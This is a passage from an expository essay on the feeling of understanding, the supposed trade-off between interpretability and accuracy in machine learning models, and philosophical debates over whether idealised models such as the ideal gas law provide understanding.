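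Examples can show that the feeling of understanding is fallible, but not how often it is wrong. Trout says that people have had more false experiences of understanding than genuine ones. This is plausible for the history of medicine, but such experiences are hard to count. Ylikoski also objects that Trout relied on studies of general overconfidence, whose methods other psychologists have criticised, and cited no studies about explanations. Ylikoski thinks the experiments with zippers are better evidence because they specifically measure overconfidence about mechanisms.

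The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argued in 2021 that people treat clarity as a signal to stop inquiring. If he is right, anyone who can make a bad theory feel clear can keep people from finding its flaws. The data scientist who accepted the spike at 38 seems to have stopped for this reason, although nobody was trying to persuade them of a theory. The apartment experiments fit his argument less well. People who saw the equation missed more mistakes, but the eight-input equation overwhelmed them, so they are unlikely to have found it especially clear. People may therefore miss an error either because a model feels clear or because following it takes up all their attention.

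*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the problem will grow as search engines and AI systems make answers easier to get. People may count what they can look up as something they know, or take a shallow answer for a deep one because they trust its source. Keil's account of the zipper gives some reason to believe this prediction. If people confuse what they know with what they can see in front of them, they will have more chances to make that mistake when an assistant is always available.

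### Can people learn to judge their own understanding?

The feeling of understanding may be useful even though it is often wrong. Nobody has time to understand everything completely, so people need some signal that they know enough to act. Ylikoski, drawing on Keil, describes the feeling as that signal. People who lack it know to look for more information or leave the matter alone, and the pleasure of satisfying curiosity helps keep scientists working. On this view, it is a mistake to treat the feeling as understanding itself, which Ylikoski defines as an ability. Someone who understands a thing can say what would happen if it were different, and other people can test whether the answer is right.

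Trout is closer to this position than some critics have assumed. Henk de Regt, a philosopher who gives understanding a central place in science, complained in 2004 that Trout had denounced understanding as irrelevant or even dangerous. Trout replied in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* that this was a fundamental misinterpretation. According to *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, Trout thinks understanding is an objective property of a person and denies only that the feeling of understanding is good evidence.

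Practice might make the feeling of understanding more reliable. Ylikoski suggests that writing explanations out in full could help, because it would show people more often where they fail. But he knew of no studies that had tried this with explanations, and research on reading suggests that people do not easily learn to judge how well they understand a text.

Scientists have particular trouble checking their own understanding because there is often no expert answer to compare it with. Ylikoski adds that journals give detailed rules for presenting data and methods but hardly any for presenting explanations, and that researchers must rely on other specialists whose understanding they can't test. *The Flatland Fallacy* similarly argues that simplistic explanations in psychology can leave researchers feeling that they understand something much more complex.

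Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, accepts that individual scientists may have many of the same gaps in understanding as everybody else, but attributes the success of science to the ways scientists learn to draw on what other people understand. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends two habits for exposing weak explanations. The first is preregistration, in which researchers write down their predictions and planned analysis before they see the results, leaving less room for hindsight. The second is to state a theory as a formal model, which turns a vague idea into definite predictions that can fail.

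Both habits depend on feedback from the right cases. The apartment hunters saw the true prices of ten apartments during practice, but these were ordinary apartments, so the hunters learned nothing about the price of a third bathroom. If a hospital sent its asthma patients to intensive care, its doctors would keep seeing them survive and could grow more comfortable with the rule that asthma is protective. In the radiotherapy example, doctors who judged the model by its rising accuracy would become more confident in it as it did more harm.

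## Does an interpretable model have to predict less well?

People are poor judges of whether a clear model is right, but they can measure how well it predicts if they have enough test cases. In the 2001 paper that named the Rashomon effect, Breiman argued that clear models usually predict worse than obscure ones, a conflict between simplicity and accuracy that he called the "Occam dilemma". "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors," he wrote, and he gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction.

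Rudin called this trade-off a myth in the paper about COMPAS, and argued in 2025 that Breiman's claim is not generally true. Part of the disagreement is about what "simple" means. Breiman seems to have meant straight-line equations and the trees produced by CART, a 1984 program that builds a tree by rules of thumb without checking whether a different set of questions would make a better tree overall. Newer programs can search for the best small tree, which Breiman's computers could not do. Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, as these trees and many GAMs do.

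*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the 2018 credit competition. The data contain 23 facts about each borrower and whether they defaulted. An eight-layer neural network had an AUC of 0.792, logistic regression 0.801, and the readable two-layer model from the competition 0.806. These figures varied by 0.02 or more between test sets, so the order means little, but the network had no visible advantage. A modern program took eight seconds to find a decision tree with seven leaves that was right about 72% of the time, the same as the best black boxes.

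### From noise to simple models

Rudin's group has tried to explain why such ties are common. Their argument uses the Rashomon set, which contains all the models of a given kind that fit a dataset about equally well. If F is the collection of possible models and θ is a small tolerance, such as one percentage point,

Rashomon set = every model in F whose error ≤ lowest error in F + θ

Rashomon ratio = number of models in the Rashomon set ÷ number of models in F

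If there are a million possible trees, the best is wrong 25% of the time, and 2,000 are wrong at most 26% of the time, the Rashomon ratio is 0.2%.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, start with noisy outcomes, which the available inputs do not fix. Whether a released prisoner reoffends may depend on whether he finds a job, which nobody knows on the day of release. A simple way to imitate such noise is to flip each recorded outcome with probability ρ. A model that was wrong in a share e of cases is then wrong in a share

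e′ = e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ

With e = 10% and ρ = 20%, the new error is 26%. The variance of the error on a single case is e(1 − e), so it rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. In a test on 100 people, the measured error will typically differ from the true error by about 4.4 percentage points instead of 3.

Higher variance makes it easier for a model to look good on its training data by luck. Semenova and colleagues prove a limit on how much luck can flatter the good models:

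true error − training error ≤ (2/3n) ln(R/δ) + √((2σ²/n) ln(R/δ))

Here n is the number of training cases, R the number of models whose true error is close to the best, and σ² the largest variance among them. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 cases, a million good models and δ = 5%, raising the variance from 0.09 to 0.19 raises the limit from 6.6 to 9.2 percentage points. A higher limit allows a larger gap but doesn't guarantee one. But in experiments on four real datasets, the gap for decision trees of a fixed depth grew as the researchers added noise.

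A careful modeller notices the gap by testing on held-back cases, and switches to a simpler kind of model that is less able to fit chance patterns. In the same experiments, the tree depth that did best on held-back cases fell as noise increased. Simpler kinds of model also tend to have a larger Rashomon ratio. As trees get deeper, the number of bad trees grows much faster than the number of good ones, so a larger share of shallow trees are good. Semenova and colleagues proved this for trees under certain assumptions, and found the same pattern in 19 datasets.

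The last step is to show that having many good models implies having a simple one. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), Semenova, Rudin and Parr treat models as points in a space, where models with similar predictions are close together. They assume that every good complex model has a simple model within some distance δ, and that small changes in predictions cause only small changes in error. Each ball of radius δ inside the Rashomon set must then contain a simple model. A larger set has room for more non-overlapping balls, so it contains more models that are both simple and accurate.

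The argument depends mostly on the assumption that simple models can approximate complex ones. Without it, a million equally accurate models might all be complex variations on the same complex pattern. Rudin states the assumption openly, and it is plausible for many tables of data, but it has to hold for models that people can read. Rudin and colleagues support it with a theorem that a single tree can reproduce any boosted collection of trees, but that tree has to be deeper and may be far too large to fit on an index card. Modellers can also respond to noise by penalising complexity inside a large model, which makes it mathematically simpler without making it readable.

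Semenova, Rudin and Parr also calculate how likely it is that at least one simple model is good if the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. With 100,000 simple models, a Rashomon ratio of 0.0053% gives a better than 99% chance. But when they estimated the ratio for trees of depth seven on 38 datasets, even the "large" ratios were about 10⁻³⁷%. By the same formula, the same chance would then require about 5 × 10³⁹ simple models. They call the random sample artificial, so this doesn't refute their argument, but the calculation gives little support for simple models in real data.

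Their experiments give better support. On the datasets with the largest ratios, five methods ranging from logistic regression to boosted trees came within about five percentage points of each other. But methods sometimes tied when the ratio was small, too. A modeller can therefore take a tie between very different methods as a quick sign that it is worth searching for a simple model, but not as proof that one exists.

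### Noisy and determinate outcomes

Rudin uses noise to explain why researchers have had different experiences. From 2007, Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using dispatchers' typed notes and records of cables dating back to the 1880s. No complex method improved on logistic regression, which power engineers could read. Their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem, so interpretability made the predictions more accurate.

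Computer vision is different because the image determines the right answer. A photograph either contains a chair or doesn't, so a better model can keep reducing its errors towards zero. Large neural networks dominate vision and language, which Rudin classes as non-noisy, but have made little difference to predictions of reoffending, loan default or illness. On this view, Breiman's dilemma should mostly disappear for noisy outcomes but may remain for non-noisy ones.

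The division is useful but has exceptions in both directions. Almost any method can read the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set, because the digits look so different from one another. Semenova, Rudin and Parr likewise found large Rashomon ratios in some datasets with little noise. Language is a harder case for the theory. The next word in a sentence is a noisy outcome by Rudin's definition, since the same opening can continue in many ways, yet large networks predict it much better than small models do. The preceding words contain a lot of usable information, and no model that fits on an index card can use most of it. So a complex model's advantage seems to depend on how much pattern the best simple model misses, and noise is only one reason that amount might be small.

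The same reasoning explains why imitating a black box with a simple model is often harder than replacing it with one. Once someone has chosen a complicated model, it always gives the same output for the same inputs. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect simpler imitations to be less faithful, even where a simple model could predict the noisy world as well as the black box does.

### Comparisons on tables of data

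Most tests of the trade-off use tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column is a named fact about it. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early comparison by Hand, in which simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining gap could still matter in medicine or lending, but newer interpretable models have narrowed it.

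The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, is a generalized additive model (GAM), so it adds up one curve per variable. It can also add tables for selected pairs of variables. Training begins with flat curves. The program fits a very small tree that uses only the first variable, say temperature, to predict the model's current errors, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the temperature curve. It then does the same for each of the other variables, and cycles through all of them many times. The finished curves are lookup tables. As *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out, the numbers that a doctor looks up and adds are an exact explanation of the prediction.

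Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, compared an EBM with two leading black boxes, LightGBM and XGBoost. Both add up the predictions of many decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and a single tree can combine several variables. The comparison also included three compact methods: RuleFit, which extracts if-then rules from a collection of trees, and two versions of Krishnamoorthy's own method, IAIML, which searches for pairs of variables that predict well together. The table gives averages over 24 real datasets, in areas such as credit, marketing and health. Each model was tested on cases that were not used to train it or choose its settings.

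| Model | Average AUC | Average number of components |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 3,051 |
| EBM | 0.9080 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | 0.9003 | 133 |
| IAIML-R | 0.9002 | 140 |
| IAIML-A | 0.8980 | 134 |

AUC measures how often a model ranks a case with the outcome above a case without it. In 10,000 such pairs, LightGBM on average ranks about 14 more correctly than the EBM does. Differences between datasets were far larger. The median AUCs are further apart than the averages, at 0.9354 for LightGBM and 0.9258 for the EBM, so the near-tie in the averages doesn't mean the two models tied on every dataset.

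Krishnamoorthy also built 16 artificial datasets, and the EBM had the highest average on these. In one, the outcome depended on two pairs of variables hidden among 100, and no variable was much use by itself. The EBM scored 0.956 and IAIML-A 0.960, while LightGBM scored only 0.870. A readable model can therefore beat a more flexible one when its form suits the problem, but it can do much worse when its form does not. On a dataset based on remainders after division, IAIML-A scored 0.710 because it could combine variables only by adding, subtracting or multiplying them. IAIML-R, which describes combinations as patterns, scored 0.997.

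In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common methods on 20 datasets. They trained models 68,500 times to give each method a fair choice of settings. The common methods were linear or logistic regression, decision trees and five black boxes, according to *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026). Kruschel and colleagues found "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data. This means that black boxes aren't the only models that can be highly accurate, though a black box may still predict better on some datasets.

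*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of interpretable models, did not include black boxes. It tested nine interpretable methods for predicting numbers and seven for choosing between two categories, on 216 real datasets. On the 137 datasets with numerical outcomes, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were usually the most accurate. On the 79 with two categories, the methods had no stable ranking. Because interpretable models differ in accuracy, a study that compares black boxes only with linear regression may greatly exaggerate the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

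Billa and colleagues also found that methods which search for very compact models take much longer to train. They call this an "interpretability tax", though the models may be no less accurate. Semenova, Rudin and Parr explain that, for many kinds of model, finding the best small one is a very hard computational problem, while finding a good large one is fairly easy. A team that tries only the easy methods may therefore miss an accurate simple model and wrongly conclude that there is a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

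### Does a model with thousands of terms count?

The EBM nearly matched LightGBM, but it needed an average of 2,278 table entries to do so. Nobody could memorise them, so the EBM fails Lipton's test of simulatability if the test applies to the whole model. But a reader can see at a glance from a curve with 100 entries that risk rises after age 65, and a single prediction uses only one entry from each curve or table. Krishnamoorthy warns that the components in different kinds of model are not equivalent. Changing one entry in an EBM affects a narrow range of one variable or pair of variables, while a variable's effect in LightGBM may be spread over hundreds of trees.

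An EBM is therefore highly traceable, and its parts are easy to grasp separately. How comprehensible it is as a whole depends on how many curves and pairs it has. A dozen curves would fit on a few pages, but with a hundred curves and dozens of pair tables, a doctor could check any one of them without having much idea of what the whole model implied.

The compact methods in the table used about 135 components and scored about 0.01 lower than LightGBM, so they put roughly 90 to 115 more pairs in 10,000 in the wrong order. Whether that matters depends on the decision. Compact models don't always predict less well. On three small medical datasets, with 155 to 768 patients each, the better version of IAIML beat every rival by 0.005 to 0.01 AUC, partly because a compact model is less able to fit chance patterns in the data. But even 135 rules are more than most people can hold in mind, and the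 study did not test models short enough to fit on an index card.

An average can also hide a large loss of accuracy for a small group. Chang and colleagues found that GAMs restricted to a few variables can miss patterns and be unfair to rare groups. If a variable matters for only 1% of patients, dropping it barely changes the AUC, but those patients may get much worse predictions.

### Where readable models fall behind

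In *Shaking up the dogma*, the philosophers Grote and Buchholz accept that Rudin's argument works for predictions such as reoffending, but deny that it removes the trade-off in general. The argument needs structured data with naturally meaningful inputs, and they argue that machine learning is most useful where such data is missing. A single pixel means almost nothing, so a GAM with one curve for each pixel would be hard to interpret and inaccurate.

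Grote and Buchholz's main example is AlphaFold, an opaque system that predicts the shapes of proteins remarkably well. A small decision tree could not do the same job. They argue that this need not leave scientists with a hard choice, because accuracy clearly matters more than interpretability when the goal is to predict a structure that laboratories can then check. They seem right about which model to use, but on their account scientists still give up some understanding in exchange for accuracy, which is what most people mean by a trade-off.

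Medical images are a less clear case. Grote and Buchholz describe a neural network that compares parts of a mammogram with typical examples it learned in training, and shows doctors which areas it used. It is nearly as accurate as the best black boxes. They point out that calling such a network interpretable subtly changes the meaning of the word, since doctors can follow the comparison but not the many calculations that produce it. Rudin and colleagues prefer interpretable models but allow exceptions, including cases where there is no practical way to build one.

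Interpretable models sometimes predict less well even on small tables of data. Semenova, Rudin and Parr found that methods differed greatly in accuracy on Monks-2, an artificial puzzle with six attributes. The hidden rule is that exactly two of the six take their first value. This rule is easy to understand, but no linear formula can express it, and a decision tree needs a great many branches to do so. A simple rule can therefore look complex to someone who has chosen the wrong kind of simple model.

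Grote and Buchholz also observe that nobody seems to have proved that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. A proof would need a precise definition of interpretability, and the existing definitions depend on the reader and the task. A weak version of the claim is true by definition. If the simple models are a subset of the complex ones, the best simple model cannot predict better than the best complex one on the cases they are meant for. But this compares the best possible models, and people with limited data may not be able to find the best complex one.

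### Simple models in a changing world

The benchmarks mostly test models on cases drawn from the same source as the training data. In *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026), Lin, Hou and colleagues ask what happens when a model moves to another hospital or a later year. They assume that the outcome depends on a straight-line part, which is the same everywhere, and a curved part, which may change. A linear model learns only the straight part. A flexible model also learns the curved part, g_old, but in the new place the curved part is g_new. Apart from unavoidable noise, their average squared errors are

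linear model: average of g_new²

flexible model: average of (g_new − g_old)²

Suppose the curve keeps its shape after the move but shrinks to a fraction c of its old size. The linear model leaves the curve out, so its error is proportional to c². The flexible model keeps the old curve at full size, so its error is proportional to (1 − c)². The linear model therefore predicts better whenever c is below one half. If c is 0.3, for example, its error is 0.09 times the average square of the old curve, and the flexible model's is 0.49 times.

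When important facts are missing from the records, a flexible model can learn a rule that works in one place and fails in another. For example, doctors at one hospital might order a certain blood test at night only for patients who look very ill. A flexible model could learn that the test and a night admission together signal danger, although neither does so alone. In a hospital that tests everyone, the combination would not signal danger. Testing the model on held-back patients from the first hospital would not reveal the problem, because the rule works for them too.

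Lin and colleagues note that the threshold of one half assumes that the inputs have the same distribution in both places and that only the curved part changes. If the curve is stable, as many laws of physics are, leaving it out only makes predictions worse. Linear models can also learn straight-line relationships that fail elsewhere. The asthma rule was a single negative weight in a logistic regression, so limiting the model to straight lines would not have protected patients sent home because of it. A GAM or a model with a few combinations may be a better compromise, if tests in several places show which curves are stable.

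### Equal scores and different structures

When a simple model predicts as well as a complex one, it does not follow that the world is as simple as the model. Lin and colleagues reject this inference for linear models. The credit models also differ in which variables they rely on, as Breiman's three equations do. Rudin and colleagues shuffled one variable, the share of available credit in use, among the borrowers. The error of logistic regression rose by 23%, but the error of the readable two-layer model hardly rose.

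Models of the same borrowers also differ in whether they represent causes as combining. The seven-answer tree works entirely through combinations of facts, while a GAM with 11 variables uses none, yet both are right about 72% of the time.

Noise makes such ties more likely without making simple models truer. Suppose one model is wrong about the underlying pattern in 10% of cases and a simpler one in 15%. If chance then flips 20% of the outcomes, the formula for e′ gives measured errors of 26% and 29%. The gap has shrunk from five points to three, and a small test might not detect it, but the simpler model still gets the pattern wrong 50% more often. This may not matter much for prediction. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) write that the goal of machine learning is "not necessarily to find out the truth". For people who want to know about causes,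 Rudin recommends methods designed for causal inference.

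## Can a simple model be false and still useful?

People estimate a model's parameters from a limited number of cases. If the estimates are poor, a model that includes all the right causes can predict worse than one that leaves a cause out.

Suppose a hundred hospitals each take a sample of patients from the same population and fit the same kind of equation to predict blood pressure. Their equations differ because their patients do, so they give a hundred different predictions for the same new patient. Bias is the gap between the average of these predictions and the average blood pressure of people with that patient's inputs. It usually comes from an equation with the wrong shape or a missing input, and larger samples don't remove it. Variance is the average squared distance of the predictions from their own average. It comes from the luck of each sample, and it shrinks as the samples grow.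 Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, combines the two in a standard formula:

expected squared error = noise variance + bias² + variance of the prediction

The noise variance is the scatter that no equation with these inputs could remove. An equation with a bias of 3 and a variance of 4 adds 3² + 4 = 13 to it. An equation with no bias and a variance of 20 adds 20, so it predicts worse even though it is right on average. Someone who wants to explain blood pressure tries to remove the bias, because a biased equation misrepresents what is going on, but someone who only wants to predict it can accept some bias in return for a larger cut in variance.

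### Leaving out a real cause

Imagine that blood pressure depends on age and on diet:

blood pressure = β₀ + β₁ × age + β₂ × diet + noise

Half the patients eat a salty diet, coded +1, and the other half don't, coded −1. The true value of β₂ is 0.5, so a salty diet raises blood pressure by one unit. The noise has a variance of 100, so patients with the same age and diet typically differ from their average by about 10 units. To keep the arithmetic easy, we assume that diet is unrelated to age and that new patients have the same mix of ages and diets as the old ones.

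If a hospital drops diet from the equation, every prediction is 0.5 too high or too low, which adds 0.25 to the squared error no matter how many patients the hospital has. If it keeps diet, it has to estimate β₂, and that estimate has a variance equal to the noise variance divided by the number of patients.

| Patients in the sample | Error added by dropping diet | Error added by keeping diet |
|---|---|---|
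| 100 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,600 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The false equation predicts better than the true one until there are about 400 patients. With 100 patients, the estimate of β₂ is typically off by 1, which is twice the size of the effect, so about three in ten hospitals with samples of that size would conclude that salt lowers blood pressure.

The advantage is tiny in this example, since both equations have a total error of a little over 100. It becomes substantial when there are many weak causes. With twenty causes like diet and 100 patients, dropping them all adds 5 to the error, while keeping them all adds 20.

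Shmueli gives a general version of this result that also covers correlated inputs. Suppose diet and age have a correlation of 0.8. Age then carries much of the same information as diet, so dropping diet adds only 0.09 to the error, and the false equation predicts better until the hospital has about 1,100 patients. But the weight on age is now wrong. If both inputs have the same spread, it includes four-fifths of the effect of diet, much as vaccination appeared to cause harm that was due to old age in the town with flu. The correlation that reduces the error from dropping a cause therefore also makes the remaining weights misleading.

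Even when its remaining weights are right, the shorter equation is a poor basis for policy. It leaves out salt, so it gives no reason to expect a campaign against salt to work. Yet a one-unit fall in blood pressure might matter across a whole country, although it hardly helps to predict one patient's blood pressure.

Explanation and prediction can therefore call for different variables even when the data are the same. In research on eBay auctions, economists who wanted to explain prices left out the number of bidders, because the features of an auction that affect its price also affect how many people bid. A forecaster predicting the price before the auction starts also has to leave that number out, but only because nobody knows it yet. Once bidding is under way, the number of bidders so far helps predict the price. Shmueli recommends judging every model on both explanation and prediction,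 and reporting the two separately.

### Why simplicity helps with prediction

A hospital that doesn't know the true effect of diet doesn't know the break-even point either. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike developed a method for such cases. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* recounts how the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used it in 1994 to explain why simpler theories often predict better.

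Akaike showed that a model's fit to the data used to build it overstates how well it will predict, and that the overstatement grows with the number of estimated parameters. When the noise variance σ² is known, his correction amounts to choosing the model with the lowest score:

score = (sum of squared errors ÷ σ²) + 2 × number of estimated parameters

In the blood pressure example, adding diet improves the score only if it reduces the sum of squared errors by more than 200. Even an irrelevant input would reduce the sum by about 100 on average, because the computer can adjust the input's weight to fit chance patterns. The real effect of diet reduces it by a further 0.25 per patient, so the average reduction reaches 200 at 400 patients, the same break-even point as before.

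A good score for a simple model is therefore not evidence that the model is true. Salt raises blood pressure in patients at both a small hospital and a large one, but the equation without diet will usually score better at the small hospital because there is less data there. Forster and Sober's argument supports expecting better predictions from the shorter equation in that case, but it doesn't support believing that salt is harmless.

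Counting parameters also has a loophole, which Forster and Sober noticed themselves. After fitting the long equation, a statistician could fix all its weights at their estimated values and call the result a new model with nothing left to estimate. It would fit exactly as well as the long equation and incur no penalty. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* responds that people should balance fit against simplicity only among models they have some reason, apart from the current data, to consider. The new model fails this test because the data are the only reason to pick those weights.

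### Laws that describe nothing exactly

A forecaster can justify a falsehood in a model if it reduces the forecast error. Scientists also use falsehoods to understand things, which is harder to justify. An idealisation is a deliberate falsehood that simplifies a model, such as a frictionless plane. Ladyman, in *Idealization*, gives the example of Newton's first law, which concerns bodies that no outside force acts on, though there are probably no such bodies.

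The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in the 1983 book *How the Laws of Physics Lie* that the great laws of physics explain so much because they idealise. Newton's law of gravity gives the force between two masses, but two electrons fly apart because their electrical repulsion is vastly stronger than their gravitational attraction. Adding "if no other forces are acting" would make the law true, but it would then apply to almost nothing, whereas physicists use it to explain tides, orbits and falling apples. Someone could reply that the law correctly describes gravity's part of the total force on the electrons, but Cartwright doubted that such parts are real.

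Levins had a more practical reason for accepting false models. Biologists would like their models to be general, realistic and precise, he wrote, but nobody can maximise all three at once. Many fishery biologists gave up generality, measuring what mattered for one species over a short period to get precise predictions for that species. Physicists who moved into biology usually gave up realism. They left time lags and the animals' physical condition out of their equations for predators and prey, and hoped that many of the errors would cancel. Levins and the ecologist Robert MacArthur preferred to give up precision. They often used graphs that specified only whether a curve rose or fell. Such graphs could show that one kind of species should have a wider diet than another, but not how much wider.

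Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that these qualities cannot always vary independently, so there is no necessary trade-off among them. Odenbaugh replies, much as Levins himself did, that Levins was describing the difficulties people face when they model complex systems, not a formal relation between the properties of finished models. This reading preserves the trade-off but weakens it, because better computers and measurements can reduce some of those difficulties, although they help less with the limits of what people can follow.

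### Does the falsehood itself help people understand?

Both sides of this debate accept that idealised models are useful, but they disagree about whether the false parts of these models contribute to understanding or only make the true parts easier to reach. Both use the ideal gas law as a test case. For one mole of gas (a fixed number of molecules), the law is PV = RT.

Physicists can derive the law by assuming that gas molecules don't interact at all. Each molecule can then be anywhere in the volume V, whatever the others are doing, so the number of possible arrangements of N molecules is proportional to V multiplied by itself N times. The pressure depends on how fast the logarithm of that number, N ln V, grows with the volume:

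P = kT × d(N ln V)/dV = NkT/V

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, and Nk equals R for one mole. If the molecules interact, the position of each affects all the others, and an enormous sum over all their positions replaces the simple product.

Doyle, Egan and colleagues point out in *Non-Factive Understanding* that the derivation of the ideal gas law assumes molecules don't interact, which is false of every gas. The law itself relates pressure, volume and temperature without referring to molecules, and it is nearly true of many gases. The assumption even conflicts with the rest of the derivation, because a gas's molecules must interact for it to settle at a definite temperature and pressure.

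Catherine Elgin thinks that such falsehoods belong in science permanently. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), she argues that models should leave some features out, because too much information hides the patterns people need to see. A model reveals a feature by exemplifying it, as a paint card exemplifies a colour. The card has the colour and draws attention to it, though it is otherwise nothing like a wall. According to a review of Elgin's book *True Enough*, inaccurate models provide understanding only if they are connected to reality in this way.

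In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik defends a similar view with an example from biology. Game theory can explain cooperation among bacteria and among governments, because in both cases cooperating can leave everyone better off. The explanation relies on the false assumption that strategies spread exactly in proportion to their success. A biologist could replace this assumption with the actual genetics of one species of bacteria. The new account would be more accurate, but it would no longer apply to governments or show the pattern they share with bacteria.

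Potochnik adds that scientists keep using idealised explanations long after more accurate ones become available, which would be odd if they valued only truth. They also choose different idealisations for different questions about the same thing. In North America, mountain bluebirds settle on burnt land and more aggressive western bluebirds later displace them. A biologist asking why western bluebirds are aggressive can simplify different things from one asking why only some of them move. This is good evidence that explanations depend on people's interests, but weaker evidence that the false assumptions themselves provide the explanation, since people with different interests may want different truths.

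Michael Strevens accepts that idealisations help people understand, but thinks they do so by conveying something true. If we can derive the gas law while assuming that molecules don't interact, that shows that the interactions make no difference to the law. On this view, an idealisation marks a factor as irrelevant. The blog post *Idealisations in Economics*, which draws on Strevens, adds that a factor can matter to the exact value of something but not to its rough value. Anyone who wants to explain only the rough value can leave that factor out.

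Some idealisations do not fit this account. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* argues that some models distort even the factors that make a difference, and suggests that they can still explain because systems with very different physical details often behave alike on a large scale. Liquid helium may be an example. Doyle and colleagues note that physicists can treat it as a gas of non-interacting quantum particles, although its atoms interact strongly. This false model predicts that helium will change to a new state at 3.3 K. Real helium does change, but at 2.17 K, where it becomes a superfluid, which flows without friction. Doyle and colleagues say that a more accurate model doesn't imply this change. That seems too strong, since computer simulations with realistic forces between the atoms also produce a superfluid.

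Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, deny that falsehoods deserve any credit for understanding. They try to show, for each leading example, that the false assumption only makes calculations easier or a feature more noticeable, that a more accurate model gives the same insight with more work, and that the false model succeeds only where it agrees with the accurate one. For gases, the more accurate model is the virial equation:

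PV/RT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

B represents interactions between pairs of molecules, C those among groups of three, and so on. When the volume is large, the terms after the 1 become tiny, which leaves PV = RT. A physicist can therefore learn that interactions hardly matter in a thin gas without pretending they are absent.

One objection is that people might never have noticed this without the simple version. Sullivan and Khalifa reply with a deliberately silly story about people who can grasp that Einstein's intelligence has no effect on gases only by picturing gas particles as a community that has banished Einstein. The story helps them reach a truth, but it would be strange to credit it with scientific value. The example shows that helping someone isn't enough to give a model such value, but not that the ideal gas is no better than the story, since the ideal gas helps almost everyone who studies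 the subject and gives correct numbers for thin gases.

Kareem Khalifa has argued for both sides. He co-wrote *Non-Factive Understanding*, which concluded that a falsehood can provide understanding at least as good as a more accurate replacement. That paper counted making calculation easier and showing more clearly which factors are irrelevant as parts of understanding, while his later paper counts them as conveniences. Both papers use the same derivation of the gas law, so more facts about gases are unlikely to settle the disagreement.

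The meaning of "understanding" changed. Sullivan and Khalifa distinguish understanding what a model says (legibility) from understanding the thing it represents. Crackpot theories are often legible. This distinction seems right, and it is close to the one between comprehensibility and structural accuracy. But Potochnik's point still holds, because accurate models of a gas don't help a person understand gases if that person can't follow any of them. Sullivan and Khalifa can accept that people need legible models, but they would still say that a model's truth makes it worth reading.

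*Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* interprets even Elgin as saying that falsehoods give people access to partial truths in a model. Potochnik agrees that the ideal gas law itself should be approximately true, even if the assumptions behind it are not. So neither side defends a simple model whose main claims about the world are badly wrong.

### Carbon dioxide at 300 K

Carbon dioxide at room temperature provides a test for both sides. The van der Waals equation corrects the ideal gas law in two ways:

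P = RT/(V − b) − a/V²

The number b accounts for the space the molecules take up, which raises the pressure, and a accounts for their attraction to each other, which lowers it. For one mole of carbon dioxide, with volume in litres and pressure in atmospheres, b is about 0.043 and a is about 3.59.

At 24.6 litres, both equations give a pressure of about one atmosphere, differing by only 0.4%. At 1 litre, the ideal gas law gives 24.6 atmospheres. The van der Waals equation gives 22.1, because it adds 1.1 for the molecules' size and subtracts 3.6 for their attraction. It is also an idealisation, and the measured pressure is slightly lower, just under 22 atmospheres.

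Strevens's account works well at 24.6 litres, where interactions make almost no difference to the pressure. At 1 litre, they change the pressure by a tenth, but the same derivation still leaves them out as irrelevant. The ideal gas law predicts that halving the volume doubles the pressure. In the van der Waals equation, halving it from 24.6 litres multiplies the pressure by 1.99, and halving it from 1 litre multiplies it by 1.78. At 1 litre, the simple model is therefore still useful for explaining why squeezing the gas raises its pressure, but not for explaining by how much.

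For the mole of carbon dioxide in 0.1 litres, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 246 atmospheres. The actual pressure is about 66 atmospheres, because part of the gas has liquefied. The law assumes that molecules don't attract each other, and such molecules would not form a liquid at this temperature, so the idealisation can't explain why the gas liquefied.

The ideal gas law can also be accurate when interactions matter. According to the van der Waals equation, at about 1,026 K and 1 litre the molecules' size adds 3.8 atmospheres of pressure and their attraction removes 3.6. The ideal gas law is then wrong by only 0.2%, a smaller error than for the thin gas at 300 K. (In real carbon dioxide, the two effects balance at a lower temperature.) Someone who saw only the close match might conclude that the interactions make no difference, when two sizeable errors have nearly cancelled. An accurate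 output is therefore not enough to show that what an idealisation leaves out is irrelevant.

The virial equation handles all of these cases except the liquid. With the same values of a and b, the first correction, B/V, is −0.4% at 24.6 litres and −10% at 1 litre, and it is zero at 1,026 K. This supports Sullivan and Khalifa, since the more accurate equation gives the simple law and shows where it fails, which the simple law alone does not show.

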